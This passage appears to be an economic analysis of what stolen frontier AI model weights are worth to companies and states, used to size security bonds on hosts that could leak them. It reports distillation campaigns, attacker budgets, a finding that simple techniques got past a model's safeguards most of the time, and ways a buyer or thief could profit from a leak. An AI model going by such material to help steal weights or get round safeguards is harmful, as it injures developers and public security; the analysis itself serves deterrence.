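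Spending on final training runs and spending on research can move in opposite directions. GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Valuing the two models' weights by the cost of their final training runs would therefore put the newer and better model below the older one.

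Total spending has grown several-fold since the period Denain and Wu studied. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

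Much of this money pays for serving customers and should be excluded from a replacement cost. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on serving its models, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of it went to serving customers. If nearly all the rest went to research, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on research computing in those six months. Applying the shares in the table to that sum gives $600 million to $1.4 billion for final runs, so one flagship model could well have cost more than the $400 million record.

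Some of the latest increase reflects higher prices. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter computing and infrastructure bill went on short-term commitments, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic told investors this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A buyer training a rival model today would probably have to rent at those higher prices, which would raise the replacement cost above what the owner paid.

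### Which figure belongs in the formula

The cost of the final training run is roughly the right measure of what stolen weights are worth to a buyer that already knows how to train frontier models. Such a buyer has its own data, code and experienced staff, so a stolen copy mainly saves it computing time. But it is also the least likely buyer, because it already has a comparable model and has a great deal to lose if anyone finds out.

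Everyone else would have to pay for more than the final run. A company that has never trained a model of this size does not know which mixture of data works or how to keep a run on 100,000 chips from failing, and it would learn partly from wasted runs. It would also have to pay research staff, whose compensation, including equity, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined closely. The cost of the final run therefore understates what the weights are worth to such a buyer, perhaps by a wide margin.

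The owner's whole research budget, by contrast, overstates the value of the weights. The weights contain only part of the know-how behind them, so a thief who sells them is selling less than $6 billion of research. Much of the budget also went to work unrelated to the stolen model.

Followers also avoid much of the leader's spending without stealing anything. Denain and Wu note that methods spread through publications and rumours, that a competitor can train on a leading model's outputs, and that it is sometimes enough to know something is possible. They reasoned that followers should therefore spend less on experiments for each dollar of final training. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. The low absolute sums are more telling than the ratios, because MiniMax and Z.ai each kept up a line of competitive models on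 about a thirtieth of OpenAI's research computing, though those models were some way behind the best.

A fair replacement cost for a typical buyer includes the final run, the experiments that a well-informed follower would still need, and the staff to carry them out. Nobody has measured this cost directly. MiniMax's ratio of 4.4 is the best available proxy for the experiments, because MiniMax is the clearest case of a company catching up with others' help. However, the ratio rests on one company and one video model about which little is known.

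### How fast the cost of matching a model falls

A model's replacement cost is highest on the day it comes out, then falls for two reasons. Better methods cut the computing needed to match the model by a factor of 2.8 a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Chips also improve, and Cottier and colleagues assume that the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year (0.14 orders of magnitude). Together, these trends cut the cost of matching a given model almost fourfold a year. If a model costs $400 million to train today, matching it would cost about $100 million in a year and $26 million in two.

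Neither rate is a current measurement. The chip estimate excludes the one-off gains from less precise number formats, which would make the estimated fall faster. But a chip shortage can raise rental prices enough to cancel a year of technical progress.

Progress in methods may have sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the past year and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half and attributes more of the acceleration to growth in computing for experiments. The cause affects how quickly others can catch up. Followers can rent similar AI assistants and speed up too if those assistants are the cause, but followers with fewer chips fall behind if the cause is experiments. In Tadepalli's model,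 software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45, so a follower with the same staff and a tenth of the computing progresses about a third as fast as the leader.

For many buyers, free models matter more than any of this. Several companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best of these models on an index of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A buyer who wanted that ability could therefore match a seven-month-old closed model without paying for any training. The lag may be longer for other abilities, and it would grow if these companies stopped publishing their weights. But while it stays this short, the price of stolen weights should drop sharply within a year of the model's release, well before training an equal model from scratch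 becomes cheap.

This also limits the price on the first day. A buyer who can wait half a year for an equally good free model will pay only for the months before it is available, so only buyers who cannot wait will pay high prices.

### Three values for V

The evidence supports a wide range for a newly released frontier model sold to one buyer:

| | V | What the buyer would otherwise pay for |
|---|---|---|
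| Low | $400 million | The final run alone |
| Middle | $2.5 billion | The final run, a follower's experiments and staff |
| High | $10 billion | All the research that put the leader half a year ahead |

The low estimate is the cost of the most expensive known run. It applies to a buyer with good methods and its own chips, for whom stolen weights replace a few months of computing time. It could be too low by a factor of two or three if unrecorded runs cost as much as Anthropic's research spending implies or if the buyer has to rent chips at cloud prices.

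Multiplying the middle value, $400 million, by MiniMax's ratio of 4.4 gives about $1.8 billion for computing. If staff make up 29 per cent of the total, the lowest share that Cottier and colleagues found, the total is $2.5 billion. It would be $4.6 billion with Z.ai's ratio of 8.1, and about $700 million with 1.2, the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' older range. Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* reports that Jeetu Patel, the president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 billion to $5 billion. Patel gave no breakdown, and Cisco sells equipment to the companies that build these models, so his estimate is weak support for a figure in the low billions.

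The high value is for a buyer who starts from the best free model and has to repeat everything the leader did to get about six months ahead of that model. Anthropic's research computing cost about $6 billion in the first half of 2026. If staff make up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost, the total is $8.5 billion to $12 billion. It would be higher at the third quarter's spending rate, but no sensible follower would repeat every failed experiment, so $10 billion is already a generous estimate.

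The middle value is the most reasonable default for a bond. The most likely buyer is a company or state-backed laboratory that can run a frontier model but has not managed to make one, and it would need much more than a single training run to catch up. Each of the three values is the most one buyer would pay, and a seller of stolen goods would usually get less, since the buyer takes a legal risk and has no recourse if the file is incomplete. Selling to several buyers would raise the total. Three who do not compete with each other could together pay up to $7.5 billion at the middle value.

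The three values also leave out the cost of waiting. A company that expected to make $200 million a month from the model and needed six months to build its own would pay up to $1.2 billion more than the model's replacement cost. For a commercial buyer, that premium depends on how much a frontier model earns while it is still ahead of its competitors.

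## Revenue earned by one model

To a company that wants to sell access to a stolen model, the weights are worth the profit it expects to make from them. The owner's sales are the best guide to how large that profit could be, but developers report sales for the whole company and not for each model. An estimate for one model therefore needs four figures:

model's earnings = (quarterly revenue − quarterly cost of serving customers) × model's share of sales × quarters of strong sales.

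### What Anthropic's models earn

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and from an amended version a week later. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. Third-quarter revenue rose to $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and computing costs rose to $9.9 billion, according to TMTPost. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

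| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue less computing | 1.4 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Operating profit is the wrong measure of what a model earns because it is what remains after salaries and every other running cost. In the third quarter, those costs included a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, which does not affect what the weights are worth.

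Revenue minus computing costs is a closer measure, but it still deducts too much, because those costs include research on future models, which a thief running a stolen copy does not pay for. According to Tully, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. By this measure its models would have lost money, even though a growing number of customers were paying for them.

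Only the cost of serving customers should be subtracted from revenue. Downing put that cost at less than a third of the computing bill in the first half of the year. A third of the second quarter's bill is $1.9 billion, and subtracting it leaves $9.7 billion. If the same proportion held in the third quarter, $13.7 billion was left.

Cloud companies' fees must also be subtracted. According to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies keep part of what the customer pays. If they keep 20 per cent, an invented figure, the surplus falls to $8.5 billion in the second quarter and $12.0 billion in the third. The $6.0 billion in the table is therefore a cautious figure for the second quarter.

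### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI is still a private company, and its financial figures become public through people who have seen them. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that its revenue was about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, and that its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable because, when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue while OpenAI counts only the part it receives (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI records $80 of revenue. If half of Anthropic's sales go through clouds that keep 20 per cent, its third-quarter revenue would be $15.3 billion by OpenAI's method. The difference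 does not affect the surplus, which is calculated after subtracting the clouds' share.

OpenAI's planned $50 billion of computing for 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter, which is more than its revenue. Subtracting the whole bill would again give a negative value, for a product that 金融界 says has more than 100 million paying users. If serving took a third of the bill, which was the most it took for Anthropic, OpenAI would have had about $5.8 billion left in the third quarter. The real figure could be lower, since OpenAI also serves many people who pay nothing.

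News reports more often give the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (You and Bye), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September. These figures are a misleading guide to one model's revenue because much of the coming year's revenue will come from models the companies have not yet released.

### How long a model sells well

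More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading coding model, was released in late 2025, according to You and Bye. Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 were out by late October 2026, when *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed customers' complaints about them. On average, a version of Opus therefore remained the newest for about four months or less, which is consistent with Azhar's figure.

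Customers can switch quickly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from per-token charges and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's, though the summer may also have reduced demand.

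The 80 per cent figure overstates how quickly an old model's income disappears, because Anthropic was growing so fast. A fifth of third-quarter revenue is $3.4 billion, while all of its models earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter. Models released before the spring could therefore have kept up to 70 per cent of their first-quarter sales and still accounted for less than a fifth of third-quarter revenue. Two quarters is a reasonable estimate of how long a flagship model sells at full strength, but the model may still earn a good deal afterwards.

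By the one figure available, prices are falling more slowly than sales are shifting to new models. Nolan reports that lower prices on new versions and discounts for large customers reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3 per cent of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. But customers were also getting better models, so the price of a given level of ability fell faster. OpenAI made "aggressive price cuts" over the same period, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The main effect of keeping an old model's price unchanged in such a market will be to lose customers.

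### A worked example

Suppose one model brings in half of Anthropic's sales for two quarters, and take the cautious surplus of $6 billion a quarter:

$6 billion × 0.5 × 2 = $6 billion.

The figure of one half is a guess, because no public breakdown of sales by model seems to exist. The 80 per cent from recent models could come almost entirely from one of them or equally from four. The next table varies one input at a time.

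| Input | Low case | High case | Model's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sales | 20% | 80% | $2.4 billion to $9.6 billion |
| Quarters of strong sales | 1 | 3 | $3 billion to $9 billion |
| Cost deducted | All computing | Serving only | $6 billion to $9.7 billion |
| Price, with the same usage | 10% lower | 10% higher | $4.8 billion to $7.2 billion |
| Quarter used | Second | Third | $6 billion to $7.1 billion |

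The model's share of sales matters most, since it could plausibly vary fourfold and there is little evidence to narrow that range. The model's owner knows the share exactly and could set a bond with much more confidence than an outsider. The range for price is small, but even a small change has a large effect on the surplus because revenue is only about twice the computing bill. A 10 per cent price cut reduces the surplus by 19 per cent if customers use no more than before.

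The model earns $1.2 billion under the least favourable assumptions about share, duration and cost, and $33 billion under the most favourable ones with third-quarter revenue. A model that came out at the start of April 2026 and made half of all sales for the next six months would earn about $10 billion, which is half the combined fuller surpluses of $8.5 billion and $12.0 billion. The owner therefore probably earns between $6 billion and $10 billion from a flagship, before the costs of sales staff and support.

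### How much of this a thief could capture

A thief could not take over most of these sales. A business that openly offered a stolen model would have to explain where it came from, and the owner could recognise the model from its answers and go to court. The marketplaces that bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue belong to companies that Fried describes as its investors, suppliers and competitors all at once. These companies would take a considerable legal risk by listing a stolen copy. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, and buyers of that size have lawyers who check where a model came from.

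A host that already sells the model lawfully is an exception, because it could serve real customers and underreport their usage without finding a buyer for the weights or disguising the model. But the owner can catch this by auditing bills, and the fraud ends when the contract does, so ordinary commercial controls suit it better than a bond against leaks.

A covert seller would have to look for customers whom the owner turns away. There is some evidence of how much such people spend. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, Fried reports. Since MarketWatch gives revenue for those months as $33.2 billion, the rule-breakers spent roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The profit from serving them secretly with one stolen model might look like this:

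- At 6 per cent of third-quarter revenue, rule-breaking customers spend about $1 billion a quarter. If half of that goes on the stolen model, they spend $1 billion on it in two quarters.
- The covert seller charges half the owner's price, because it offers no support and may vanish. It takes in $500 million.
- Serving these customers costs about $200 million if the seller is as efficient as Anthropic. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for about 23,000 chips running day and night for six months.
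- The seller keeps $300 million, which is 5 per cent of the owner's $6 billion.

This estimate is high in one respect, because it assumes that every rule-breaker switches. Hiding 23,000 busy chips and payments from thousands of customers would also be difficult, even for a host with its own data centres. Some outside experts believe that much of the rule-breaking is distillation (training one model on the answers of another), and a company that wants to do this might prefer to buy the weights outright. But the figure excludes people who never managed to open an account with Anthropic, and their demand could be large.

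A developer could use stolen weights more discreetly, by generating training data with them or by retraining them until they no longer behave like the original and selling the result under its own name. It would gain a few months' lead, but most developers are too small to make much money from that. You and Bye found that apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, every dedicated model developer had a run rate below $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026. If a company with sales of $1 billion a year tripled them for two quarters by using a stolen model, it would take in an extra $1 billion. After serving costs it would keep about $800 million, or a little over $130 million a month, which is the most it could pay a thief without losing money.

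A frontier developer could gain several times as much. OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion in a single quarter, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise to demand for its recent models and business products. An increase that size lasting two quarters would be worth about $5 billion after serving costs, nearly as much as the cautious estimate of $6 billion for the owner. But the risk of discovery could easily outweigh that gain. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, a scandal that took 1 per cent off a company's value would cost its shareholders $12.5 billion.

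For most commercial buyers, V is between $300 million and $800 million, or 5 to 13 per cent of the cautious estimate of the owner's earnings. This is well below the $2.5 billion a typical follower would spend to make an equal model, so replacement cost hardly matters for these buyers. Three of them would together pay less than three times as much as one, because they would compete for the same customers. A bond based on $2.5 billion would deter a sale to almost any company that wants the model only for revenue. A buyer with other reasons for wanting it, such as a government, could pay more than the model would ever earn.

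### How the owner can lose more than the model earns

After a leak, the owner may have to cut its prices to keep customers. At third-quarter revenue, a 10 per cent cut costs Anthropic $1.7 billion a quarter. If the cut lasts two quarters, Anthropic loses $3.4 billion, while the covert seller in the example earns $300 million. A 20 per cent cut over the same period would cost $6.8 billion, more than the stolen model's own earnings of $6 billion. The loss can exceed those earnings because customers compare models, so a cheap copy of one also lowers the price of the owner's other models.

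The company's stock market value is the most its shareholders can lose, though lenders and suppliers with long contracts could also lose money if it failed. In October, Tully reported an anticipated valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic then sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, reached $114.99 and fell to about $95 by the afternoon (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). On 2 December they traded at $112.71 (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*, 2026), which corresponds to a valuation of about $2 trillion.

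None of this is a useful guide to V. Investors who value the company at $2 trillion are paying mostly for future models and for the staff, customers and computing contracts needed to make them. They are also paying for its cash. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the company raised $107.3 billion from the share sale and a private placement alone. A thief gets none of this. One model earns $6 billion, which is 0.3 per cent of the valuation, and the thief gains only a fraction of that $6 billion.

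Valuations are also too unstable to put in a contract. Anthropic's value fell by about $360 billion from its high on the first day to that afternoon, though nothing had happened to its weights. Professional estimates differ even more. MarketWatch reports that an analyst at the research firm PitchBook valued the company at $1.42 trillion, or $1.27 trillion if it spends heavily on computing and revenue does not keep up. Constantin reports that New Constructs, another research firm, thought it might be worth as little as $144 billion.

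The share price does matter to a thief that owns shares in the model's developer. Some hosts do, including Alphabet and Microsoft, which bought shares in the private placement. A host with $5 billion of shares loses $50 million for every 1 per cent that a leak takes off the price, even if nobody traces the leak to it. That potential loss works like a small extra bond, unless the host sells its shares first.

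The other effect raises V. Now that anyone can trade Anthropic's shares, a thief could bet on a fall in their price and then let the leak become known. A bet of $5 billion would earn $250 million if the shares fell by 5 per cent, nearly as much as six months of covert sales. However, publicity about the leak and the broker's record of the trade would also raise the thief's chance of getting caught.

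## What stolen weights are worth to a state

A company that wants to sell access to a stolen model will pay no more than it expects to earn. A government has no such limit, because it may want the model for finding weaknesses in other countries' computers, analysing intercepted messages, designing weapons or helping its own AI companies catch up. But, as with a company, the cheapest alternative still limits what it should pay a dishonest host, counting both money and delay:

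price ceiling = the smallest value of (cost of the alternative + months of delay × value of a month).

Many governments can buy access as ordinary customers, but this doesn't work for a state that developers refuse to serve or that doesn't want a foreign company to see its questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that the company does not sell access to Claude in China, for national security reasons. China also has strong developers of its own, so its alternatives to stolen weights are easier to price than those of other states.

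### Waiting for an equal model

A state that waits for a comparable downloadable model instead of stealing weights loses only time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that delay by counting the days between a closed model first reaching a score and a major downloadable model matching it on release. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best downloadable model on 3 December, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. Three earlier flagships were 71 to 130 days behind on release, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

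The Chinese government does not have to wait for Moonshot to publish anything. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which cuts the wait to 52 days. On a different index that Willison cites, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three leading closed models at 53. By that measure, a state that stole nothing was hardly behind. Raschka warns that American developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But a host can leak only a model that the owner has given it, and most hosts probably receive a model around the time of its release.

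A state would wait longer for open-weight models to match the frontier in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for two other Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months for general ability since January 2026, and seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate for general use and six and a half months for cyber operations, but a state that cares about one particular ability could wait longer.

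Export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying may also lengthen the lags to as much as nine months, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Copying the model through its answers

The wait is short partly because Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic counted these exchanges, each a question and its answer, in February 2026 and again in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

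| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | none | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

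The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax later used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models, and Anthropic believes it used the reseller to collect customers' exchanges. Alibaba ran the largest campaign. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges by early June, so most of the 151 million came later.

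Anthropic doesn't say what these exchanges cost, but list prices can be used to estimate it roughly. By Willison's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, twice the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If an exchange has 5,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, it costs 6 cents at Opus 5.5's prices. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges then cost about $800,000, Alibaba's 151 million cost $9 million, and all 190 million in the September column cost $11 million. Long software tasks could easily use ten times as many tokens, which would bring the total to about $110 million. The copiers targeted older versions of Opus, which may have had different prices, and they may have paid less because some of their accounts used stolen cards.

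Even the higher total is small beside the cost of training a frontier model. These counts come from a company that was asking its government for protection, and outsiders cannot check them, but copying would still be cheap unless they were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The legal risk also seems modest, since American export controls do not cover such copying, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Fortune*.

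Copying gives a state only part of the model, and only after a delay. The copier has to train its own model, which takes time and chips. The lags that Raschka and Barry measured already include any gains from copying. Copying also works only on models that the copier can access. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which are not open to the public, and reports that Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because of Fable's safeguards. If developers manage to prevent copying, a state will wait longer for an equal model and have more reason to pay a host for the weights.

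### What a month of lead is worth

The price of the wait depends on what one month is worth. A stolen model that moves a Chinese developer forward by a month saves it roughly what it would have spent in that month. MiniMax and Z.ai spend $141 million and $216 million a year on research computing. Adding staff, at 29 to 49 per cent of the combined total, brings each company's spending to between $17 million and $35 million a month.

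Revenue gives a similar order of magnitude. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had passed an annual run rate of $1 billion, which is $83 million a month, and much of that is spent on serving customers. A month's lead would increase a developer's sales, but it could hardly be worth more than the month's total revenue.

A state can share the weights among its companies. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of copying its models: the six in the table and SenseTime, which bought transcripts from resellers. If each gained a month worth $35 million, the total would be about $250 million. This estimate could be too low, because the spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai date from 2024 and 2025 and Alibaba is a much larger company, or too high, because not every developer will gain a full month from the weights.

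A state in a race with the United States might instead value a month at what the leader spends to move forward by one. Anthropic's research computing cost about $1 billion a month in the first half of 2026, or up to $2 billion with staff. The wait for an equal model then has these prices:

| Value of one month | Based on | Three months, general use | Six and a half months, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
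| $35 million | One follower's spending | $105 million | $230 million |
| $250 million | Seven followers' spending | $750 million | $1.6 billion |
| $2 billion | The leader's spending | $6 billion | $13 billion |

The middle row is the best default for a state with an AI industry like China's. If the lag grew to nine months, the weights would be worth $2.25 billion at the same monthly value. These prices all assume the weights are stolen on the day of release. A copy that arrives two months after release, when an equal model is a month away, is worth a third as much for general use.

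### Breaking in without the host

A state can also try to steal the weights itself. In its 2024 study, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by what they can put into a single operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions:

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | up to $1,000 |
| Lone professional | One person, several weeks | up to $10,000 |
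| Crime syndicate | Ten people, several months | up to $1 million |
| Leading state group, standard operation | 100 people, a year | up to $10 million |
| Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 people, several years | up to $1 billion |

The third class also includes insiders, who have less money but better access. RAND considers the leading states capable of running more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful at the highest level.

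The budgets leave out what a state has already spent on tools and access. RAND warns that the cost of developing an attack from scratch is a poor guide to what a state pays, because states reuse their capabilities. It cites an American military budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and alleged North Korean spending of $400 million to $800 million. A $1 billion operation spread over three years would take about 9 per cent of the American sum each year and roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the North Korean one.

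The average cost of a successful theft depends as much on the chance of success as on the budget, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows that chance. If a standard operation costs $10 million and works one time in ten, a state that keeps trying spends an average of $100 million per success. If only a top-priority operation costing $1 billion can work, the average is $2 billion if it succeeds half the time and $10 billion if it succeeds one time in ten. Operations that take a year or more must begin before the developer releases the model, so a state would aim them at a developer or a host and take whatever models it found there.

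Breaking in can cost a state far less than waiting. A state that expects to break in for $100 million should not pay a host $750 million, however much it wants the model. Good security against outsiders therefore raises the price a dishonest host can ask. If better defences cut the success rate of standard operations from one in ten to one in a hundred, the average cost per successful theft rises to $1 billion. Waiting is then cheaper than breaking in, and the most a state would pay a host for weights for general use rises from $100 million to $750 million. An owner who invests heavily in security therefore needs larger bonds as well.

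### Whether a lead is worth far more

AI companies' spending may be a poor measure of what a military advantage is worth. Anthropic first gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could carry out sophisticated attacks on software unaided. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the about five months before GLM-5.3 reached similar ability (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). A hostile state with the same model could have looked for the same flaws and kept them secret.

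RAND uses $500,000 as an example of what a serious flaw in the Chrome browser might cost. At that price, 10,000 flaws would be worth $5 billion, although most of them were surely less useful. If one in ten was worth that much, the total would be $500 million, and if one in a hundred was, it would be $50 million. Defenders with the same model would also have been fixing many of these flaws while the state was collecting them.

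A state loses the advantage of stolen weights once their abilities become common. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Fasano and colleagues add that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. After a few months, a state can therefore get a similar weapon for free. But those months may be enough for a state preparing for war to get into power grids or military networks and stay there, and no market price measures the value of that access.

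The other large benefit of stolen weights is faster AI research. Suppose a stolen model doubled the research labour available to Chinese developers for three months, until an equal model arrived. In Tadepalli's model, where progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55, they would work 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast and gain an extra 1.4 months of progress. At $250 million a month, that adds $350 million to the value of the weights. A tenfold increase in labour would make research 3.5 times as fast and add 7.6 months, or $1.9 billion. However, AI labour also needs chips, which would leave fewer for experiments.

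These additions are large but of the same order as the earlier estimates. Much higher values depend on the stronger assumption that faster research compounds, so that a state a few months behind never catches up. In that case, waiting is not an alternative to theft. Chinese models have so far stayed within months of the leaders, which is evidence against the assumption, but a government might not want to rely on that. If it believes the lead will decide the balance of power, it should be willing to pay whatever breaking in costs, which could be $10 billion or more against a well-defended developer.

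### How chip shortages limit the gain

Weights are of little use to industry without the chips to run them. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A better model would have worsened the shortage by attracting more customers.

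China as a whole is short of AI computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

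Chip shortages cut the industrial value of stolen weights much more than their value for espionage. If a third of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill went on serving customers, that was $3.3 billion, which at $2 per chip-hour pays for about 750,000 chips running day and night. A state would need chips on that scale to supply a stolen model to its whole economy. It would have to take most of them away from domestic models that are nearly as good, so it would gain only the difference in quality. An intelligence agency, however, could do a great deal with 2,000 chips, which would cost about $9 million for three months.

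Export controls limit how much a state can use stolen weights, but they also make the weights harder to replace. With fewer chips, Chinese developers take longer to match a new model, which is one reason Ahmed gives for a possible nine-month gap. For cyber operations, which need few chips, this delay probably matters more than the limit on use, so export controls are likely to raise what an intelligence agency would pay for the weights.

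### When the buyer repays the bond

A state can remove the threat of losing a bond by promising to repay it.

In the earlier example, three hosts each posted an $80 million bond, and a one-in-four chance of losing all three bonds was enough to prevent a theft worth $60 million. Suppose a state willing to pay up to $750 million offers each host $100 million for its share and promises to refund all three bonds if the hosts forfeit them. The state expects to pay $300 million plus a quarter of $240 million, or $360 million. Each host makes $100 million whether or not investigators trace the leak.

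The bonds have not prevented the sale. They have only added $60 million to its cost, and in general they set a minimum price. With m hosts in the coalition, the state must expect to pay at least p × m × B, so the bonds deter the sale only if

p × m × B > the state's price ceiling.

A smaller bond is no longer enough to deter cautious hosts, because the state refunds any bond they forfeit and can easily afford the loss. If the forfeited bonds go to the owner, the arrangement resembles a compulsory sale. The state gets the model, and a quarter of the time the owner gets $240 million from the hosts, which the state refunds to them.

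The minimum price depends heavily on the chance of tracing the leak. For a coalition of three hosts it is:

| Bond per host | Minimum price if p = 1/4 | Minimum price if p = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $60 million | $12 million |
| $500 million | $375 million | $75 million |
| $1 billion | $750 million | $150 million |
| $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion | $375 million |
| $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

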